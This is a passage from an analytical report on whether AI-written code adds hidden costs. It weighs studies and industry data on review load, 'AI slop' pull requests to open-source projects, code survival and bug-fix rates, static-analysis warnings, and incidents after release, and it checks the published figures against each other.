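The evidence that core contributors reviewed more is weak, because the interval around the estimated 6.5% increase runs from about 1% fewer reviews to 14% more. The evidence that they reviewed across about 5% more projects than before is firmer.

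It is also doubtful that core contributors made fewer commits because they were reviewing more. Xu and colleagues estimate that each did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, and ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164 commits. Core contributors opened no fewer pull requests than before, so some may have put the same work into fewer commits. The study had data on which language each project used, but not on who used Copilot. It also cites research by Hoffmann and colleagues that found the reverse, that Copilot moved developers towards coding and away from managing projects.

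### Reviewing inside companies

Since developers moved from that early Copilot to agents, the load on reviewers has grown by far more than 6.5%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company roughly reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

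The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers did not do twice as much careful reading. Some of the extra checking was therefore never done. If the unreviewed changes contain faults, whoever handles the resulting failures will have to do the repair.

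Authors also faced delays. Their AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than their other changes of similar size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay probably reflects busy reviewers more than faulty code. The comparison can't rule out, though, that managers labelled some kinds of work as AI-written more readily than others.

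In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' own experience at Microsoft, where they worked and where developers have wide access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers for about 50 minutes each, choosing most of them for their heavy reviewing loads. Then, in July and August 2026, they emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and got 2,590 usable responses (9%). Only some respondents saw each question. Between 242 and 317 people answered those in the table, which asked how reviewing had changed since their colleagues began writing code with AI.

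| What reviewers encounter | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| A change that is too large | 60% | 13% |
| An author who can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Doing a less thorough review than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| A description that lacks needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions of changes improved, perhaps because AI writes them for people who used to leave them blank. But a description can list what changed without giving the reason. Interviewees said they often had to ask whether the author had meant to include something, and the answer was often no. After a long attempt to coach somebody's AI tool through review comments, one interviewee said the shift put "zero responsibility on the authors".

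Tiredness also makes it easier to miss problems. In the survey, 56% agreed that reviewing drained them more than before and 24% disagreed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how people view their email in nearly every case, which the team noticed only after merging it.

Several interviewees worried that their teams were losing track of their own code because too many changes arrive for anyone to read and learn from. The survey did not confirm this. 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the code and 38% disagreed, a difference well within what chance could produce. Respondents were much clearer that review had become less of a chance to mentor colleagues, with 62% agreeing and 19% disagreeing. If this harms the company, the harm will come years later, when today's junior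 developers have to find the faults.

All of these answers are self-reported, and people who misjudge how much time AI saves them may also misjudge how much extra work it creates. Some respondents may have replied because review annoyed them. But Microsoft sells Copilot, so it had little to gain from these findings.

Most reviewers also write code, so the same person can save two hours as an author on Monday and lose one as a reviewer on Tuesday. The burden of reviewing doesn't seem to even out across a team, as it would if everybody reviewed about as much as they wrote. The interviewees, most of whom did a great deal of reviewing, said that authors now ignored more of their comments and respected their time less, while the randomly chosen survey respondents reported slight improvements on both. A company that averages its survey answers would miss the burden on the few people who do most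 of the reviewing.

### Contributions from strangers

Outsiders have always sent poor pull requests to open-source projects, but writing one used to take some effort. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, now complain of "AI slop", low-value machine-written work that its sender has barely read. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) collected their statements. FastAPI, a popular Python project, calls such submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort", comparing them to attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, object to "babysitting someone's Claude instance via the code review process".

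The measured rise is smaller than that language suggests. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) forecast the 2025 activity of 294 widely used projects from their 2023 and 2024 activity, then compared the forecast with what happened. Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, which is about 520 extra a week across all the projects, or fewer than two per project. The merge rate for people who contributed only once was about nine percentage points below the forecast, a relative fall of 18.18%.

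However, one-time contributors sent only about 25 of those 520 extra pull requests. People who had contributed more than once sent the rest, so strangers can't be the whole explanation. The study has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2025 would also show up as an effect of AI.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They searched 10,000 popular projects up to the end of July 2026 for pull requests with words such as "slop" in the title or label, and removed false matches by hand. They found 1,786 in just 76 projects, with about 42% in Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python tool Click. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July.

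These are minimum figures, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. Each one seems to take little work to reject. Of those that maintainers closed unmerged, half were closed within about six hours, the median number of comments was one, and maintainers gave no reason for closing 439. At ten minutes each, July's 335 would have taken about 56 hours across all the projects. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the work would be modest for open source as a whole, but it falls on a handful of people, many of them unpaid.

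Good contributions can be more work to handle than bad ones. On 1 February 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders to report security flaws because they were getting too many worthless AI-written reports. By April, the project's lead developer wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports were no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15% or 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

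Maintainers can close a worthless report in minutes, but a real flaw needs a fix, a release and a public notice. The faults were already in curl, so this isn't rework caused by AI, and repairing them benefits everyone who uses it. Still, the person who found the flaw with an AI tool spends little time on it, and the curl team does the rest of the work. A developer of HAProxy, another open-source project, commented under the post that his team expected the effort to save time later because it was clearing bugs that had been in the code for ten years or more.

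Projects have responded mostly by making it harder to contribute. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found ten kinds of countermeasure in projects' AI policies, most commonly closing pull requests, blocking the people who sent them, and banning autonomous agents. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes projects that require approval before anyone may contribute, cap the number of pull requests per person, or no longer accept pull requests.

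When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which responses they were likely to adopt, 73% chose stricter automatic tests and 71% chose rejecting suspicious submissions without review. Only 34% were likely to bring in more people to help sort submissions. The first two responses take maintainers less effort, but they also shut out newcomers who did nothing wrong. Projects recruit future maintainers from those newcomers, so they may end up with even fewer reviewers.

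### Can AI do the checking too?

If AI can review code as easily as it writes it, much of this extra work might be temporary. The best-known evidence comes from a retrospective test by Anthropic, which found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Skilled engineers had written that code and their usual checks had let the bugs through, so AI review seems to catch some things people miss.

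Anthropic's test does not show that AI can replace human reviewers. It included only bugs that had already escaped the existing checks, so it did not measure how many bugs Claude would have missed that people do catch. Anthropic, which sells the AI reviewer, also did not publish the number of incidents or false alarms.

Whether the review is worth having depends on how much time people spend on false alarms. The hypothetical team from the earlier calculation makes 100 changes a month and has two incidents, each taking up 30 hours. Catching a third of them would save 20 hours a month on average, or 12 minutes per change. If the review caught nothing else, it would save time overall only when people spent less than 12 minutes per change reading and dismissing its comments. At Anthropic, where an incident may affect millions of users, the limit would be much higher.

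*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is closer to an outside test, since none of the researchers worked at the company while they studied it. As human review fell, the share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and reverts did not become a larger share of changes. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But AI review reached everyone at about the same time, so the study can't separate its effect from that of other changes. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody has noticed or that developers fix in other ways.

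Newman and colleagues looked for signs that AI review had reduced the burden on reviewers and found none. Reviewers who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. Among users, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But 54% said its comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on it too much.

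Among the organisational changes respondents had tried or seen, the one they most often named as helpful was expecting authors to review their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before anyone else sees it. This returns the checking to the person who saved the time. Nobody has measured how much it helps at this company, and it depends on authors doing it. One engineering manager asks his team to run an AI reviewer before submitting a change, then runs it again himself to see whether they did.

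## Is AI-written code rewritten or reverted more often?

When a reviewer misses a fault, the repair usually appears later in the project's history. Most projects keep their code in Git, which stores every commit (a saved set of changes) with its author, date and message. Researchers can use those records to find changes that AI wrote and check whether people alter or remove those lines sooner than human-written ones.

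Studies of open-source projects have reached different conclusions about whether AI-written code is rewritten or reverted more often than human code. Rahman and colleagues describe one study in which human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent tested, and another in which changes by Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor needed less follow-up work than human changes. They reran five published study designs on the same data, and changing one measurement choice changed the result of each.

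### How researchers follow a line, and where they go wrong

The most direct evidence that AI wrote a change is a signature. Some agents commit under their own account, and others add a line to the commit message naming themselves as co-author. A signature shows that a tool took part, but not how much it wrote. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 pull requests attributed to agents and judged that people had written the substantive changes in 6.2% of them. Code pasted from a chat window has no signature, so it is counted as human-written. Like missing labels in company records, this narrows the measured difference between AI and human code.

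Researchers can also date a project's adoption of a tool by when the tool's settings file first appears there. This method covers unsigned work too, but it shows only that somebody set the tool up, not how many people kept using it.

Researchers then have to follow the identified lines through later commits. If a developer at the online shop moved the address rules to another file, a tracker that went by line number could record every line as deleted, though the text hadn't changed. Files that developers copy in from outside or generate automatically distort the results more, because developers tend to replace them whole. In Rahman and colleagues' sample, such files held 34.1% of the human lines and under 4% of the agents' lines. Including them and counting every line equally raised the share of human lines changed by the end of 2025 from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the agents' share stayed at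 about 23%.

Researchers often search commit messages for keywords to learn why somebody changed a line. In one version of the team's analysis, a search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the words agents use to sign their commits. This made preventive maintenance appear to account for 29.7% of changes to agents' code, compared with 18.8% for human code. With the error corrected, the reasons for changes were much the same for both kinds of code.

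Statistical tests can also mislead, because a single commit may rewrite thousands of lines. When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 versions of one comparison showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. After they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three versions did, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

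### Agents' code lasts about as long but needs more bug fixes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 active open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They report the comparison as a hazard ratio:

HR = rate at which people or agents change AI-written lines ÷ rate at which they change human-written lines

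Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how soon AI-written and human-written lines are changed. Their ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, where a value above 1 means that AI-written lines change sooner. In the raw figures, 75.8% of agents' lines were still unchanged at the end of the period, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But agents' lines were newer on average, so there was less time to change them, and the projects differed greatly.

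*Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by Rahman's team, compared code within the same projects and found that agents' lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human ones. There was no gap in the first two weeks, but one built up over months. For agents' code, the size of a file and how often people had recently edited it predicted change better than the text of the code did. A line in a frequently edited file is likely to change even if there's nothing wrong with it.

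Xia and Miller found, however, that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a rate 51% higher than human lines. Within 180 days of the merge, a bug fix had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The relative difference is large, but it amounts to only about 13 extra lines in every thousand. They could not tell whether agents' code was also reverted more often. They estimated its revert rate at 1.42 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54. Khosravani and Mockus's results on reverts are mixed, so they don't answer the question either.

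The extra bug fixes may partly reflect how the researchers classified commits. When Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, the finding that agents' code needs more corrective work depended on the classification method. Two other results that don't depend on keywords still support it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified each fix and found that the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for human merges in the same project. Xia and Miller also ran a security scanner before and after each commit and found that, per line of code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many potential weaknesses as people did, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. Agents' code in open-source projects probably did need somewhat more repair, at least up to May 2026.

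Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written, so the extra repair took people less work than the rates suggest. The amount of extra repair also varied widely between projects. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was ten percentage points higher, agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to human lines. But together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested, including review, test changes and existing debt, explained only about 6% of the variation between projects.

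### Warnings that stay in the code

A faulty line can survive for years if nobody notices the fault, so *Debt Behind the AI Boom* tracked flaws instead of lines. It covers 302,579 commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 public projects. The researchers ran static analysers, programs that search code for known bad patterns without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They attributed a new warning to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the warning was still there in the project's latest version.

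Of the 484,366 new warnings found, 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain without breaking it, such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. Correctness problems made up 6.0% and security problems 4.7%. The warnings were concentrated in 9.1% of the commits, which averaged about 17 each, and only about one commit in 180 introduced a correctness problem. In one of those, Devin's code for the Firecrawl project used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

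Of the warnings the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. That number is hard to interpret because the study has no baseline for human-written code. The researchers argue that they could not build a reliable one because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written code can also persist for a long time.

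The agents' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, about 86% of the warnings were real, and the automatic check of whether a warning had survived was right about 85% of the time. The method counts warnings as resolved when someone deletes the whole file, so the 22.7% survival rate may be too low.

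The study's figures by age allow a rough comparison of older and newer tools. The third column shows warnings per commit.

| When AI made the commit | Commits | New warnings per commit | Warnings still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months before the check | 17,612 | 1.2 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 1.6 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 1.4 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 1.6 | 21.3% |

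The newest commits, from roughly the start of 2026, introduced at least as many warnings each as older ones, so better models had not produced cleaner commits by this measure. But the figures don't adjust for commit size, and better models may have produced larger commits. The share of warnings still present hardly depends on their age, which suggests that most of the warnings that disappear do so within weeks and the rest tend to stay.

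The number of surviving warnings had passed 100,000 by February 2026, mostly because people were using agents much more rather than because code was decaying faster. Nearly half of all the commits were less than three months old.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares whole projects, so it doesn't need to determine whether a person or AI wrote each line. It covers 806 GitHub projects with a Cursor settings file, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison group is 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months.

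The method was difference-in-differences, as in Xu and colleagues' study of Copilot. Because the projects adopted Cursor in different months, He and colleagues had to predict how each would have developed without it:

Effect = actual level after adoption − predicted level without Cursor

The prediction starts from the project's usual level, adds that month's change in projects that hadn't adopted Cursor, and adjusts for the project's size, age and number of contributors. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, which makes the prediction more credible.

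| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of code that is duplicated | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +41.6% | Yes |

The averages don't show how brief the gain was. In the month of adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity persisted. He and colleagues also found that increases in either warnings or complexity tended to reduce the number of lines a project added later, and they concluded that the accumulated technical debt was slowing the projects down. A team that measured its savings only in the first month would have reported a large gain and missed these later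 problems.

Another possible explanation is that some developers installed Cursor because a big new feature was due. Output would then jump and fall back, and the project would remain more complex, even if Cursor made no difference. Matching projects on their past activity can't rule this out, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person's plans could easily produce the pattern. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, so a fall in them doesn't necessarily mean that useful work slowed.

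The study's findings may not apply to today's agents. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, and the data end that August. Developers in the comparison group may also have been using other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time, which often already included some AI.

### GitClear's figures

GitClear was among the first to warn that AI-assisted code doesn't last. In 2024 it forecast that churn, by its two-week definition, would double. Its latest report, written with GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, now says churn rose "only somewhat", according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

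Other measures changed much more. Duplication, which GitClear defines as five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat, rose by 81%. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign that developers are reorganising existing code for reuse, fell by 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year fell by 74%. Code that hides errors instead of dealing with their cause rose by 47%.

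AI can't be the whole explanation for the 70% drop in moved code if GitClear's other numbers are right. According to the report, a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. If those commits were the same size as the others and moved no code, moved code would have fallen by only about 25%. Either AI-assisted commits are far larger than the rest, many of them are unlabeled, or developers have also changed how they work without AI. The decline also began early. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% by 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%.

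Duplication results also depend on definitions. He and colleagues found no significant rise in duplication after projects adopted Cursor, but their software usually counted only repeats of at least ten statements, so it would have missed many of the shorter ones that GitClear counts. The fall in changes to old code is even harder to interpret, because GitClear sees it as neglect, while in a survival study the same trend would make code look more durable.

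GitClear sells measurements of this kind to engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in worrying results, but it also publishes results in AI's favour. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code to compare developers by how much they used AI, over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Regular users produced about 4.2 times as much as non-users, including four times as much test code, but their churn was 9.4 times as high.

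Most of the output gap came from who the regular users were, since their own output had risen by only about 25% from a year earlier. Harding suggests that they were often senior engineers, worked at start-ups, or used AI most in their busiest weeks. The 9.4 figure also compares different people, so selection effects may explain as much of it as they do of the 4.2. The absolute difference is small, at 87 churned lines a week against 9. Regular users made about five times as many commits, so they churned roughly four lines per commit against two.

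### What churn can mean

Harding himself says that churn is not a pure signal of bad code, since it can also come from causes such as an indecisive product plan. Suppose the online shop's developer uses AI to build three layouts for the address form, merges them all, shows them to a few customers and deletes two. This creates a lot of churn but no defect, and before AI she might have sketched the layouts on paper instead. Churn can also miss problems, since the three copies of the address rules cause no churn until the shop changes courier.

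Xia and Miller found that about a quarter of the agents' lines had changed by the end of their study, but bug fixes accounted for only about 4% of lines within six months. A company that counted every changed line as rework would overstate its repairs several times over.

Someone still has to review the two experimental layouts that the developer threw away, and her estimate of the time she saved won't include that work. To separate experiments from repairs, a company would need records of why people changed the code and whether it had failed. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), for example, draws on incident records as well as code history.

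### Has AI code caught up with human code?

In June 2026, Anthropic believed, based on staff opinion, that Claude's code was roughly as good as its engineers' and would be better within the year. Independent evidence for that period is mixed. Xia and Miller's results on bug fixes and security suggest that AI-written code had not caught up. *State of Software 2026* (2026), published by Software Improvement Group, a firm that sells assessments of code, reports that AI-generated code has more maintainability issues than human-written code. Rahman and colleagues' survival results and the *Echoes of AI* experiment fit better with the two being about equal.

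Parity at Anthropic is plausible despite these findings. Xia and Miller pooled a year of code from several agents, ending just before Anthropic's article appeared, and many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse in late 2025. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, while agents' code fared worse in projects that merged more without review. Parity at Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence of parity at companies with weaker checks.

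Anthropic could test its claim by publishing how often its staff revert or repair Claude's code, but it would have trouble finding human-written code to compare it with, because Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges and automatic generators produce some of the rest. The comparison would have to use human code from earlier years, when the company's systems were different.

More code also means more repairs, even at equal quality. At the human rate in Xia and Miller's study, bug fixes would change 270 of every 10,000 merged lines within 180 days. If a company merged 80,000 lines instead, bug fixes would change 2,160 of them at the human rate and 3,200 at the agents' rate, so most of the increase would come from volume.

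Wordier code needs more repairs for the same feature. Suppose a feature takes 1,000 lines by hand and 1,830 with AI, based on Kwa's rough figure for the difference in length. If both versions needed bug fixes at the human rate, about 27 of the hand-written lines and 49 of the AI-written lines would need one within six months. At the agents' rate, about 73 of the AI-written lines would. The gap may be smaller if the extra lines are mostly comments and tests, which are less likely to break the product. But even if each AI-written line were as good as a person's, the feature could need nearly twice as much repair, and a line-by-line comparison of quality would not show it.

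## What do failures after release show?

A project's history shows that somebody fixed a line of code, but rarely whether the fault reached a customer first. At the online shop, the commit that removed the address feature would look like any other revert, and the misdirected parcels would appear only in the support team's records. Evidence about harm to users has to come from companies' incident logs, surveys of the people responsible for live systems, or outages serious enough to make the news.

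### Low and high adoption in Faros' data

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers about two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software that connects to its customers' code, task, release and incident systems, so the company can compare the extra output with the later failures.

Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption, and calculated how much each measure had changed. It defined adoption as the share of developers who used an AI tool each week. Agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own, so people were still directing almost all of the work.

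| Measure | Change from low to high adoption |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Epics (large features that take several work cycles) completed per developer | +66.2% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Code churn | +861% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |

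Faros defines an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches real users. Churn here means the number of lines deleted in a quarter divided by the number added, counting only merged code. This differs from GitClear's two-week measure, so the figures aren't comparable.

These teams got more done, and Faros considers the rise in epics the result most closely tied to business outcomes. They also had more failures. The net saving depends on how large that increase was, and the figures don't all agree.

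### Do the figures fit together?

If monthly incidents rose 57.9% and merged pull requests rose 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36), but Faros reports a 242.7% rise. For all three figures to describe the same teams, total merged pull requests would have had to fall 54%. Because merges per developer rose, the teams would have had to lose about 60% of their developers.

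One possible explanation is the way Faros combined the teams. It calculated a percentage change for each team, and its description of the method doesn't explain how it turned thousands of those changes into one number. Averaging them can give a very different answer from adding up the incidents and the pull requests first. Here is an invented example with two teams:

| | Merged pull requests | Incidents | Change in incidents per pull request |
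|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100, then 200 | 4, then 4 | −50% |
| Team B | 100, then 20 | 4, then 8 | +900% |
| Both teams together | 200, then 220 | 8, then 12 | +36% |

The two teams' changes average +425%, although incidents per pull request rose by only 36% overall. Team B might have switched from building its product to maintaining it, which would cut its merges for reasons unrelated to code quality. Faros removed outliers, but a few teams like this can still pull up an average.

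Different measures may also come from different companies. Faros published a measure if at least six companies supplied the data, and not every customer records incidents in a form that Faros can use. For instance, only about 10% of the dataset had figures on how often teams released software.

The figures for bugs are also roughly consistent with each other. Bugs per developer rose 54%, and dividing by the rise in merges gives an increase of about 33% per pull request, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports. A rise of about a third in failures per merged change therefore fits most of the data, though the tripling of incidents per pull request does not fit this pattern. In its report, Faros says that the probability of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled, but in a later article it calls the figure "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to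 several incidents.

Even a rise of a third doesn't show that the code got worse, because the average pull request was 51.3% larger. Faros says it has not yet adjusted the failure figures for size. A rough version is possible with the published numbers, assuming that the number of developers stayed the same and that all the figures describe the same teams:

| Failures measured against | Bugs | Monthly incidents |
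|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +33% | +36% |
| Completed tasks | +15% | +18% |
| Lines changed | −12% | −10% |
| Completed epics | −7% | −5% |

The code may have had slightly fewer failures per line. That means little if AI takes more lines to do the same job, but failures also rose a little less than the number of large features delivered. On these numbers, a company that wanted all the extra features got them at about the old failure rate per feature. A company that counted only the hours its developers saved would still have missed a 54% rise in bugs that somebody had to fix.

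### Churn and review time

The 861% rise in churn, to 9.6 times the earlier level, is hard to interpret. If developers used to delete more than about ten lines for every hundred they added, they would now be deleting more than they add, and their code would be shrinking. More likely, some teams started with very little churn, so a modest change in lines produced a very large percentage increase.

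Faros gives three possible explanations for the deletions and says its data can't show which is right. Developers may be replacing AI code that turned out to be inadequate, clearing out old systems that were previously too much work to change, or returning sooner to improve code they had never liked. Only the first is clearly rework. Faros nevertheless promotes the report by claiming that rework is rising faster than output.

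The report has two more direct measures of rework. The share of finished tickets that somebody later reopened rose by 12.6%. Restarts, where a task returns to "in progress" after reaching a later stage, rose by 13.8% per developer, less than the rise in completed tasks. A newer Faros report puts the rise in restarts at 66.7%, so the problem may have worsened since March 2026, or the sample may have changed.

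The median time in review rose to 5.4 times its earlier level, but reviewers didn't necessarily spend 5.4 times as many hours reading. The figure comes from systems that track the stage of each piece of work, so it probably includes nights, weekends and time spent waiting for a busy colleague. Delays have a cost, but counting them as hours of labour in the formula for net saving would be a mistake.

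### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison isn't randomised. AI use has grown so quickly that a team's highest-adoption quarters will usually be its most recent, so this is mostly a before-and-after comparison. The effect of AI is mixed with the effects of anything else that changed in those two years, such as layoffs, new products, or stricter incident logging. AI tools can also raise the bug count by finding old faults, as the maintainers of curl discovered.

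Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any quality measure that AI didn't affect would be missing, and the published list looks more uniformly dramatic than the full set would. *Acceleration Whiplash*, from the newsletter Refactoring, found the same trend in other industry reports but called Faros' version "quantitatively worse".

Faros has a commercial interest in both the problems and the gains it reports. It tells managers that most companies can't see these problems without detailed measurement, which it sells. It also lists the gains of 66% in epics, 33.7% in tasks and 16.2% in merges among the improvements seen by organisations using Faros, though in the report they are associated with the use of AI.

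### Failed releases in DORA's surveys

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025 rather than release logs. It combines the answers about releases into two scores. Throughput covers how quickly and how often teams release changes, and how quickly they recover from a failed release. Instability combines measures of failed and unplanned releases.

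In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. In 2025, people with higher AI adoption reported more throughput, but they still reported more instability.

All of this is self-reported, but the instability result is more believable than most survey answers about AI. DORA's adoption score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust its output, so heavy users are partly people who think well of AI. They still reported more failed releases. They also rated their code quality higher, so people can sincerely believe that their code is better while their team spends more time repairing releases. Of all respondents, 59% thought AI had improved their code and 10% thought it had made it worse.

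Releases can also become less stable while code improves. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking a release. A release of five changes fails 4.9% of the time, and a release of seven fails 6.8% of the time. If AI leads teams to put more changes in each release, more releases fail even though no single change is riskier. Faros' data fit this explanation, since merges rose while the teams with release data released 11.7% less often.

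DORA tested whether higher AI adoption weakened the link between instability and its usual harms, such as burnout and poorer product performance, and found no evidence that it did. This result does not support the argument, made by some people, that instability matters less when AI also makes repairs quick.

DORA and Faros disagree about who is at risk. DORA argues that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong engineering practices offer some protection. Faros claims that strong organisations deteriorated as much as weak ones, though its text gives no separate figures for the two groups. Bowley (2025), in *Findings from DX's 2025 report*, reads DX's data as support for DORA, because quality results varied dramatically with companies' existing practices. DORA's view seems safer for now because two datasets support it, although DX also sells measurement software.

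### What the failures cost

DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI is a cost model that reuses the 2025 survey, not a new one. In it, DORA works through an example of a company that makes 50 releases a year, of which 5% fail. Each failure takes four hours to fix and costs $100,000 an hour. With AI, the company makes 56 releases and 6% fail:

Extra cost = (56 × 6% − 50 × 5%) × 4 hours × $100,000 = $344,000

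The same example includes about $11 million of staff time saved. Putting larger rises in the failure rate into the formula shows how much they would matter:

| Failure rate with AI | Failed releases a year | Extra cost of outages | Share of the $11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (DORA's assumption) | 3.4 | $344,000 | 3% |
| 6.8% (a rise of 36%) | 3.8 | $520,000 | 5% |
| 17.1% (a rise of 242.7%) | 9.6 | $2.8 million | 26% |

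Even with the most alarming figure from Faros, this company would still have a large net saving. But if failures tripled and an hour of downtime cost more than about $390,000, outages would cancel the whole saving. That is far more likely for a trading platform than for an internal reporting tool.

The $11 million is the less reliable number. It assumes that AI saves about an eighth of the working time of 500 employees, after subtracting time spent on the extra failures. A company filling in DORA's calculator would probably take that figure from a staff survey, and METR's first trial showed that people can think AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down. An error of a few percentage points in the estimate would outweigh the first two rows of the table combined.

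DORA expects the rise in instability to be temporary, lasting while teams learn to use the new technology. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. There are early signs that he may be right. CircleCI, which sells tools that build and test software automatically, analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were fixing broken branches sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering faster. These checks happen before release, so they are only indirect evidence about incidents, but the data are several months newer than Faros'.

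Preventing failures also takes time. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back changes after AI helped it more than double its monthly merged changes. If such work succeeds, the number of incidents stays flat, and the incident log doesn't show the hours spent on prevention. A full calculation of the net saving would include those hours.

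### Surveys of outages blamed on AI

In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

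The 81% sounds like a failure rate, but it is the share of companies with at least one failure, and at a large company one is almost certain. If each AI-assisted change has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in n changes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A company that merges 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident if about one change in 600 causes one. With 10,000 changes, a rate of one in 6,000 gives the same chance. The survey would also need to measure how many of these companies had an incident linked to code that people wrote by hand, and that percentage might well be similar.

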